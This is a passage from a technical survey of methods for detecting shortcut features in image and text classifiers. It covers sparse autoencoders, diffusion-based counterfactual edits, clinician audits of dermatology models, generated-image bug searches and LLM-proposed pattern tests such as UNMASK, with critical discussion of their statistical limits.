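Suppose the embedding of an X-ray has two numbers, and the decoder has the directions (1, 0) for the edge of a collapsed lung, (0, 1) for a drain and (0.6, 0.8) for a monitor cable. The embedding (3, 4) equals both 3 × edge + 4 × drain and 5 × cable. The penalty is 7λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favours the cable. The cable is a sensible guess if most X-rays show only one of these things, but it is wrong for an X-ray that shows a lung edge and a drain. The features give the description with the lowest penalty, which may not be the one the model uses.

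Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best suited to discovering unknown concepts. They point out that the disappointing results come from tasks where someone names a concept in advance, then checks whether a text contains it or tries to make a model write about it. The autoencoder has no advantage there because its reconstruction contains less information than the original embedding. When the concept is unknown, a list of candidates is useful even if some are unreliable, because a researcher can label the data for a promising concept directly and check it without the autoencoder.

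Their main examples concern patterns in text and how language models produce answers. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) is closer to the search for shortcuts. The researchers trained a classifier on the embeddings of a small language model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They used only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They estimated that 67 autoencoder features affected the classifier's accuracy, and read texts that strongly activated each one. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and switched them off. The table gives results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

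| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the features the researchers removed. When they tried to judge single neurons instead, they could interpret almost none. They had planted the gender correlation themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would recognise an unfamiliar cue in such a list.

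The evidence for images is thinner. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features matched known visual concepts better than clusters or principal components on almost all measures. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found features for recognisable parts of aircraft and tested some by switching them off. Other features mixed several meanings or gave only a rough location.

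### Shifted data and null results

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and are more sceptical. They conclude that sparse autoencoders show promise for simple spurious features but often fail on data unlike the training data, and frequently return null results. The features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. In one case, a request-refusal feature found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

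*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough test, comparing classifiers that used autoencoder features with classifiers that used the language model's embeddings on 113 text classification tasks. The features gave no consistent advantage, even with little data or wrong labels, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Translating the test sentences into French lowered the AUC to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A developer who used this feature to look for the cue in French texts would wrongly conclude that it was absent.

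In the same study, a feature that responded mostly to punctuation could separate human from AI-written texts with an AUC of 0.82. The team found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then showed that an ordinary classifier would have led them to the same flaw in the data, since it too responded most strongly to punctuation. The autoencoder was therefore useful but not necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that it still has the advantage of being able to list many separate cues, which a single classifier mixes into one score. None of these studies measured how many additional shortcuts that would reveal.

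### Human and automatic labels

Human labels are cheap for a few thousand features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), five annotators judged each task and were paid seven cents each. At that rate, the 5,000 tasks needed for all of ImageNet would cost $1,750. Labelling can cost much more for sparse autoencoders, the largest of which had about a million features in Kantamneni's tests. Neuhaus's labeller spent about 4.5 seconds on each component, so labelling a million features at that speed would take about 1,250 hours.

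People also make mistakes. Neuhaus and colleagues found four neurons for the class "groom" that responded to much the same pictures, yet the crowd workers had labelled three spurious and one core. Three of the four votes were 3 to 2. Neuhaus and colleagues required two people to agree, which removes some false alarms. But their second labeller reviewed only the 337 components that the first had marked, so nobody rechecked the other 9,663.

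*DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto et al., 2024) automated the judgment for images. An image generator produces pictures that activate both a neuron and its class, and a second model measures how much of each picture the object fills. If the share is small, the neuron counts as spurious. The results agreed well with the crowd workers' labels on classes where all five neurons were core or all five were spurious. On mixed classes, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than random guessing, since half the neurons in those classes were spurious. Pennisi and colleagues blame the workers' labels, but the comparison can't establish whether the labels or the method were wrong.

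For text, a language model usually writes the label after comparing passages that activate a feature with passages that don't. To check the label, a program can have a language model mark which new passages contain the concept, then compare those marks with the feature's values. AI agents can also run their own experiments on a feature. Without such checks, a label can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

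Later tests can catch an unreliable feature, as Peng and colleagues rightly say, but they protect mainly against false alarms. If a wrong label makes a spurious feature look relevant, nobody will test it. It is therefore safer to shorten the list using measurements on the model and leave the final judgment to people. In the biography experiment, selecting features by their effect on the classifier cut the list to 67 before anyone had to interpret them, few enough for a person to read the texts behind each one.

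## Edited and generated images as tests

Suppose every X-ray that shows a chest drain also has the word "portable" written in one corner. Comparing a classifier's results on films with and without drains would not show whether it relied on the drain or the word, but editing the films can. If a film scores 0.90 for a collapsed lung, 0.88 with the drain erased and 0.25 with the word erased, the classifier relies mainly on the word. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about pacemakers and text markers.

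An edited image is a reliable test of a cue only if the edit changes nothing else. If erasing a chest drain from an X-ray also smooths the lung behind it, either change could explain a change in the classifier's score. A person can paint over a copyright tag, but most cues are harder to remove cleanly. Researchers therefore use image generators, which have their own biases. Some methods edit an existing image until the classifier's prediction changes, while others generate new images from a description.

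### The smallest edit that flips the answer

A developer who has no suspect can let the classifier guide the edit. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, set three conditions for the result. The classifier must give the edited image x′ a chosen new label y′ with high probability, x′ must look like a natural image, and it must differ from the original x as little as possible. In symbols, the method looks for the realistic image that minimises

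−log p(y′ | x′) + λ · d(x′, x)

where p is the classifier's probability, d measures the distance between the two images, and λ sets how much closeness counts. If a film flips from "collapsed" to "healthy" and the only visible difference is a missing drain, the developer has a suspect.

The edited image must be realistic to be useful as a test. Imperceptible changes to many pixels will often change an ordinary classifier's answer. The resulting *adversarial example* is close to the original and the classifier gives it the new label, but it doesn't show the developer which cue the classifier uses.

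### Steering a diffusion model

In DiME, introduced by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, the realism comes from a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. If x is a clean picture and ε is random noise, the noisy version at level t is

zₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where αₜ falls towards 0 as t rises. Given zₜ, the diffusion model estimates the mean μ and the spread Σ of the slightly cleaner pictures that could have led to it. Starting from pure noise and repeating this step produces a new picture. DiME starts from the picture under study instead:

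1. Add noise to the picture up to level 60 of 200, so that much of it survives.
2. Produce a clean picture from the noisy one and run the classifier on it.
3. Compute the gradient g of a loss that is low when the classifier gives the new label and the clean picture resembles the original.
4. Draw the next, less noisy picture from a normal distribution with mean μ − Σg and spread Σ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

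The gradient g pushes each step towards a picture that the classifier will label differently. Without it, the procedure would only restore a plausible picture. If the classifier still gives the final picture the old label, DiME increases the weight of the classifier's part of the loss and starts again.

Step 2 is necessary because the classifier was trained on clean pictures and is unreliable on noisy ones. It is also slow, because cleaning a picture at level t takes about t more denoising steps. A single edit needs roughly 1,800 of these steps.

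Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on photographs of celebrities, editing them to change whether a classifier detected a smile or a young face. They also questioned the common practice of grading such edits with a second network that counts how many facial attributes have changed, because that network may have learned the same correlations as the classifier. If it recognises a smile partly by other features that tend to accompany one, its count will be wrong in the cases where an accurate count matters.

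### Invisible changes and a second classifier

Augustin and colleagues wanted to edit pictures from ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes differ only in small details. Their method, DVCE, also steers a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, but it scales the pulls towards the new label and the original picture each to a fixed strength, so the same settings work for different pictures and classifiers.

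With ordinary classifiers, this still produced adversarial examples. One network labelled an edited ladybird "weevil" with 99% confidence, although the picture had barely changed visibly. Adversarially trained, or *robust*, classifiers are less prone to this because their gradients point towards changes a person can recognise. But a developer usually wants to examine an ordinary classifier, since robust ones are considerably less accurate, as *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) notes in applying DVCE's approach to eye scans.

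DVCE therefore uses a robust classifier as a helper. At each step, it computes the gradients of both classifiers and defines a cone around the tested classifier's gradient. DVCE follows the helper's gradient if it lies inside the cone, and otherwise follows the nearest direction on the cone's surface. As long as the cone's edge is less than 90° from its centre, a small enough step in the chosen direction raises the tested classifier's probability for the new label.

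That guarantee leaves the helper a lot of influence. If the edge is 60° from the centre and the two gradients are at right angles, the chosen direction is 60° from the tested classifier's gradient but only 30° from the helper's. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients while DVCE edited 100 images. It found that 97.73% of the angles exceeded 60° and concludes that the changes cannot be attributed to the tested classifier alone.

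*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied the cone method to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. The edits still looked meaningful because the meaningful changes came from the helper model.

A DVCE edit shows that the tested classifier changes its answer when the whole edit is made, but not that each visible change mattered or that guidance from the tested classifier alone would have produced the same changes. For example, if the tested classifier relies on a bird feeder and the helper doesn't, the helper may steer the edit away from the feeder and towards the bird.

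### Editing one suspected cue

Weng and colleagues made DiME much faster. The equation for zₜ also works backwards. Once the diffusion model has estimated the noise, one line of arithmetic gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̄ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̄) / √αₜ

where ε̄ is the estimated noise. Their method, FastDiME, runs the classifier on x̄ instead of denoising the picture all the way at every level. Editing 1,000 small photographs of faces took 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours and 10 minutes for DiME. The estimate is blurry at high noise levels, but Weng and colleagues argue that this does little harm when the cue is in one place.

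The other addition is a mask. Halfway through the process, FastDiME starts to compare x̄ with the original, marks the regions that differ most and restores the original everywhere else:

new picture = M · edited + (1 − M) · original

The mask M is 1 in the marked regions and 0 outside them. The program recalculates M at each step, so nobody has to draw the regions by hand. A mask works better for a pacemaker than for a colour cast, which affects the whole picture.

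FastDiME can explain a classifier in the same way as DiME, but Weng and colleagues mainly used it to test a shortcut they already suspected. They trained one classifier to recognise the shortcut and used it to guide the edit, then gave the original and edited images to a separate diagnostic classifier. To see whether the test worked, they trained each diagnostic classifier on three sets of images, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the disease had the shortcut. The table gives the average change in the diagnostic classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the edit added or removed the shortcut.

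| Diagnosis and suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

As expected, the change was always largest for the most biased training set. But there were also changes of up to 0.12 for the classifiers trained on balanced data. The table shows only the size of each change, and for the balanced pacemaker classifier the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. A developer with a single model should therefore check the direction as well as the size, and ideally compare the model with one trained on balanced data.

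The drain results also show that testing only removal could have missed a classifier's heavy dependence on drains. For the most biased classifier, adding a drain raised the score for a collapsed lung by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, perhaps because the edits left traces of the drains behind. There is little doubt that this classifier used drains, because its AUC was 0.98 on test data with the same bias and 0.65 on balanced data.

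Generators can also reproduce correlations in their training data. If most patients with drains are sick, a generator might make the lung look healthier as it removes the drain. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the guiding classifier only on patients with the disease, so the classifier could not use signs of the disease to recognise the shortcut. The masks helped too, but some edits still changed more than the intended feature. Other edits failed because the guiding classifier was easy to fool and stopped guiding the edit as soon as its prediction flipped.

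Edited images can also serve as training data. Delzer and Bender compared ways of repairing models that rely on shortcuts and found that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactuals to the training set, was the most consistently effective.

### Dermatologists describe the edits

A specialist may easily understand an edit to a medical image that a programmer can't interpret. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had two dermatologists describe edits made for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two classifiers came from publicly available phone apps, two came from academic research, and one imitated the winner of a 2020 competition.

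For each photograph, a generator produced one version the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, instead of with the original, cancels out any change the generator makes to every picture. The team trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two collections, one of ordinary photographs and one of photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

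The dermatologists first rejected pictures with visible flaws, which left 192 photographs, each with a pair of edits for every classifier. They then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version that classifier classified as malignant. They described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs, and the team turned these descriptions into a list of options for the rest. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

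A dermatologist would look for many of these differences. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually shifted the prediction towards melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs. On dermatoscope images, darker pigment shifted its prediction towards benign.

The less expected differences were in the skin around the lesion. Hair usually made a dermatoscope image look more benign to the classifiers, but it could have the opposite effect in an ordinary photograph. More prominent skin grooves also made images look more benign to ModelDerm and one of the apps, Scanoma. A pinker image pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". In its account of the study, Stanford HAI suggests that such cues could come from coincidences in the training images.

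Heatmaps had not revealed any of this. The team tried three kinds of attribution map and learned little more than that a classifier might be using the lesion.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the colour finding without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and reran the classifiers. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm, the other academic classifier, and more malignant scores from Scanoma, as expected from the edits. This is strong evidence that the classifiers relied on colour, because the formula changed nothing else. The team could not add skin grooves or remove a pigment pattern as precisely, so the evidence for those cues still depends on the generator.

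In an earlier version of the method, the generator caused false alarms. The team trained a classifier on pictures without any red dots, then put a red dot on every melanoma in the generator's training data. The old generator added and removed the dot as it edited, which would have led an investigator to blame a cue that was not in the classifier's training data. This happened because the generator's training rewarded "malignant" edits for resembling real pictures that the classifier scored as malignant, including their dots. The team changed the training so that an edit only had to resemble real pictures in general, and the new generator did not change the dot.

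In ordinary photographs, the malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for the competition classifier, which had learned only from images of light skin. This result is worrying but ambiguous, because the dermatologists could not tell whether the generator had changed skin tone, lighting or both. The audit also provides little information about the strength of each cue, since dermatologists may miss a subtle change that has a large effect but will record an obvious one every time, even if its effect is small.

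### Separate controls for separate cues

If a single edit changes pigment, hair and colour together, the viewer can't tell which change affected the classifier. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) uses StylEx, a generator with many internal settings that tend to control different visual properties. The program turns each setting up and down, records how much the classifier's probability changes, and keeps the settings that most often change it by more than 0.15. It then makes pictures that differ in only one setting.

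A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists reviewed the results for eight tasks. In photographs of eyes, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. Thicker eyeliner was also associated with predictions that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier used makeup as a sign of sex. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether a classifier classified it as abnormal. The panel suggested that this was because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and images from those machines vary more in quality.

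The panel was also useful when a cue had the opposite effect from the one expected. A pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar, even though both the ring and higher blood sugar are more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained were probably healthier than average, so the classifier may have learned a pattern created by the referrals.

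These explanations are hypotheses, because adjusting a setting shows how the classifier responds to a change in the picture but not why the property and the disease occur together. Some settings also produced changes that the experts could see but not describe. StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier and works better on standardised images such as X-rays than on everyday photographs.

### Generating pictures, captioning the failures and generating more

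Everyday photographs vary too much for one small generator, but large text-to-image models can draw almost anything a caption describes. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used this to search for failures without a test set:

1. Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, generates pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the classifier labels them.
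2. A captioning model describes the pictures that the classifier got badly wrong, for example as a fly on a yellow flower.
3. Imagen generates new pictures from that description, and the researchers measure the classifier's failure rate on them.
4. The program shortens the description by testing its sentences one at a time and dropping adjectives.

Step 3 protects against chance patterns in a few errors, because every description has to produce more errors on new pictures. The table shows three results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers picked the three classes at random and chose by hand which wrong label to look for.

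| Prompt | Serious errors | Particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.0032% |
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee: 0.0014% |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | Bee: 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 1.73% |

Flowers made the "bee" error about 500 times as common, but it was still rare. No ordinary test set could measure rates this low. The team generated 9.1 million pictures for the first row alone.

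The error rates on generated images don't carry over to real photographs. On ImageNet's test images, the classifier got 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish wrong. The rates for plain prompts were much lower, probably because Imagen tends to generate typical, easy examples. Imagen also generates the wrong object about 1.45% of the time even when the prompt is clear. That is more than any of the plain-prompt error rates, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been correct labels for images of the wrong object.

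Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with other generators and with real photographs. With DALL-E 2, the classifier labelled none of 30 images of flies "bee", compared with nine of 30 images of flies on flowers. With photographs from Google's image search, the number rose from none to two. If flowers made no difference, both errors would fall among the flower pictures about a quarter of the time. For photographs of crayfish, errors rose from none of 30 without a net to four of 30 with one, a result that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The real photographs therefore support the findings but are too few to confirm them.

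The search can also miss the most important part of a pattern. For Persian cats, it found the green background, but when the researchers tried cats walking in snow, the classifier made serious errors on 8.15% of the pictures, about 13 times as many. The captions of the first failures had not led the program to snow. Generators can also overrepresent unusual things. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but a blue one appeared in 9% of Imagen's crayfish pictures, so a failure on blue crayfish would look far more important than it is.

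### Editing the caption, then the picture

Two pictures generated from scratch, one of a fly and one of a fly on a flower, differ in more than the flower. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) gets closer to a controlled test by editing a real photograph. A captioning model describes the photograph, a language model changes one aspect of the caption, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. The change can be to the main subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, such as turning a photograph into a painting. A language model can edit inputs for a text classifier in a similar way, without the image step.

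LANCE also works on pictures that the classifier gets right, so it can look for shortcuts that have caused no errors. In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly recognised a dog sled, but its answer depended strongly on the dogs' breed.

Several filters are meant to keep the test fair. The program rejects a caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the correct label, since replacing the sled with something else would change the correct answer. It then uses CLIP embeddings to compare the change between the two pictures with the change between the two captions, and keeps the edit only if both changes point in a similar direction. The edited picture must also match the new caption better than the old one.

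Prabhu and colleagues found that a range of classifiers were consistently less accurate on the edited pictures. The filters catch edits that fail or go badly wrong, but they can't guarantee that only one thing has changed. Moving a hockey puck into a thunderstorm, for example, also changes the light, the colours and the visibility of the puck. The filters also depend on CLIP, so they could miss an unwanted change that barely affects its embeddings.

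### Searching for disagreement

LANCE and the method of Wiles and colleagues can find only what a caption mentions. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, search the space of pictures directly. They choose a class y and two classifiers f and g, and look for the picture x that maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, generates the picture from random noise and the numbers that encode a prompt. With the sampling method DiG-IN uses, these inputs fully determine the picture. DiG-IN can then calculate how a small change to either input would affect the disagreement, and it adjusts both step by step. The generator keeps the pictures fairly realistic, and nobody has to describe the failure in advance.

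One search compared CLIP with ConvNeXt, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the class names, and the search found that it often chooses a class when the picture matches only part of the name. It labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a metal spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". For the class "space bar", the search produced an image of the words "space bar" in front of a starry background.

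Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, for similar pictures and found real ones that produced the same errors. The errors were therefore not an artefact of Stable Diffusion, but the search doesn't show how common they are, because the team looked for pictures that fit the pattern.

Disagreement does not show which classifier is wrong. ConvNeXt labelled an empty wine glass "goblet" and another network labelled it "red wine", and neither was right. The search will also miss a shortcut that both classifiers share, such as the one that led four different networks to label bird feeders "hummingbird".

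DiG-IN can also make minimal edits, without DVCE's robust helper. It first has Stable Diffusion redraw the picture with the new class's name in the prompt, then adjusts the result to raise the tested classifier's confidence while keeping the background. This removes the helper's influence but adds Stable Diffusion's, because the first draft is made without the tested classifier and reflects what Stable Diffusion associates with the new class.

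### From real errors to confirmed correlations

These searches all begin with a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models answer open questions about pictures and learn from so much data that nobody can list the correlations in it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from errors on real questions and used generated pictures to check the suspected causes. The table shows how many questions remained after each stage.

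| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o attributed the error to a spurious correlation | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| The effect appeared in generated pictures | 124 |

In a typical case, a model answers that it is raining when shown a picture of a person with an umbrella on a sunny day. The team tested each case with twenty generated pictures, in this example ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. They kept the case if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the pictures with the umbrella.

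With ten pictures in each group, 30 points is a difference of only three pictures. A model that was right half the time regardless of the umbrella would reach that difference by chance in about 13% of cases. With three models, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 35%. Some of the 124 may therefore be false alarms, although every one had already passed a human review. The two groups also contain separate pictures rather than edits of the same picture, so other differences between them could contribute to the gap.

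Yang and colleagues then gave the original 124 questions to 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Random guessing would score 40.7%, and every model did worse. The best two, both open models, scored 37.9%. On other questions from the same benchmarks, the same models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores, 15.3%, but its score isn't comparable with the others because the team had selected questions it got wrong. The other models' poor results suggest that the same cues mislead many of them.

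Not all the cases are shortcuts in the sense of a spurious feature that predicts the label in the training data. Some are simple resemblances, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person. In others, which form the largest category at 37% of the total, the most eye-catching object in the scene draws attention away from the one in the question. Nobody counted how often these features occurred with the wrong answers in the training data, so the tests are better evidence of what misleads the models than of where they learned it.

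Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its score on the 124 questions from 16% to 42%. Training produced a larger gain in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Yang and colleagues trained it on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on the original questions for other correlations. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts for some of its correct answers, but training on a narrow set of generated pictures could also have damaged its other abilities.

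## Hypotheses written by language models and tested on data

The SpuriVerse study asked GPT-4o to suggest causes for its own errors, then tested the suggestions with generated pictures. A language model can also suggest shortcuts when there are no errors to explain. It reads some of the data, or only the name of an object, and lists features that the tested model might be using. A program then checks each feature on many examples and discards the features that fail. Most of the suggestions can be wrong without doing much harm, as long as the check is reliable.

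### Rules that a program can run

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use this approach to find shortcuts in text classifiers. Their main task is *natural language inference*, in which the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s, after training both on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs.

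The search for candidate features has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't.
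3. The program merges near-duplicates and runs the remaining rules on all 5,000 pairs.
4. A statistical test keeps the rules that predict a label, and the same test on held-out pairs has to confirm them.

GPT-4o produced 625 rules. Checking and merging left 172, and the statistical tests and a final ranking reduced these to ten.

The rule with the highest odds ratio is true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". The published figures for the held-out pairs fit this table:

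| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Rule true | 5 | 1 |
| Rule false | 499 | 999 |

The odds of a contradiction are 5 to 1 when the rule is true and 499 to 999 when it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 10.01, which is large, but the rule is true for only six sentence pairs. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a table at least this lopsided if the rule were unrelated to the label. Here that is the chance that at least five of six random pairs are contradictions, about 1.8%.

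With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 such tests, and some would pass by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the cutoff so that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted results are false. This lowered the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.004. The rules that passed then had to predict the same label in the 30% of pairs held back from the first test.

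### Removing a pattern and rerunning the model

The steps so far measure only the data and use neither classifier. To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the pattern no longer holds but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the old one. The classifier then scores both versions. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the pattern's label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

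Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the same patterns passed in three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with the changes for BERT in percentage points.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
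| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

Both classifiers learned from the same data, so every odds ratio is the same for both, but three patterns that affected BERT changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points. Odds ratios can't show this difference, and they also poorly predict the size of an effect. Sharing more than two words raises the chance of entailment only from 33% to 39%, but removing the overlap had the largest effect.

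A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edits had kept the correct label, on a strict count that rejected changes such as "never" to "rarely". If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good classifier should lower its score, so some of the measured changes may be legitimate. Label changes can't explain why the models differed on three patterns, because both models read the same edited pairs. Further support comes from HANS, a separate test set in which word overlap often points to the wrong answer. Training BERT to discount the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy there from 52% to 65%.

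A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a pattern, but Ravuru and Srivastava support this point with a weak example, the rule with an odds ratio of 10 that failed for both models. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the confirmed patterns. The rule failed the test because only 27 usable edits were available. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that a test of this size would detect such an effect 34% of the time, and with their own cutoff of 0.01 the figure would be closer to 15%. The safer conclusion is that nobody has shown that either model uses the rule.

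### Several patterns in one edit

In one of the edited pairs, the premise was that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis was that neither may take it, because no one knows the style. GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis to state that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown", and deleted "all" from the premise. These edits removed four of the ten patterns.

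By default, UNMASK removes patterns together, which makes the effect of each one uncertain. Suppose an edit removes two patterns and the probability of "contradiction" falls from 90% to 75%. UNMASK assigns each pattern the full 15 percentage points, but the true contributions could be 10 and 5, or 15 and 0. If both patterns push the classifier towards the same label, the measured change is an upper bound on the contribution of each.

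In a second task, detecting toxic online comments, all ten patterns that UNMASK found passed the joint test. Removing interjections along with any other patterns in the comment lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 24 points, but removing only the interjections produced no statistically significant change.

The temple edit also has an error in the other direction. The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as removed even though the new sentence is still a denial. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "no", the edit understates how much BERT relies on negation.

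On film reviews, none of the 13 rules that could be tested passed. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the rating well, but removing them changed BERT's probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion the classifier should detect. An edit that deletes "excellent" has to keep the review positive, so the praise remains in other words. BERT may well use "excellent", but it can still predict the rating without it. The experiment covered one model and one training run.

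Someone still has to judge whether a confirmed feature is irrelevant to the task. The largest effect in the toxicity test, about 67 points, was for words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which UNMASK lists as a shortcut even though insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. Six other patterns contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, which a classifier should not treat as signs of toxicity.

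### Associations in image search

An image search has no single right answer, so there may be no errors to count. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies models such as CLIP that rank images by how well they match a phrase. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The program then compares how often each one appears in the captions of the top-ranked images with how often it appears in all the captions.

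One search used the word "person" on FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces. Every photograph shows a person, so the query gives no reason to favour some over others. In the results of one model, AIMv2, "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common than in the whole collection, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more common. When Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 shifts had the same direction as on FairFace, but some almost disappeared. The shift for "shirt" in one CLIP model fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

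Captioners make mistakes, and Parent and colleagues argue that these mistakes can't reverse the direction of a shift. Suppose that a share p of all the photographs show a smile. The captioner mentions a smile in a share α of the photographs that have one (the true-positive rate) and in a share β of those that don't (the false-positive rate). The share of captions that mention a smile is then

αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

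If the share of smiles among the retrieved photographs is p′, their captions mention one in a share β + (α − β)p′. Subtracting the first from the second removes the β at the front:

observed shift = (α − β)(p′ − p)

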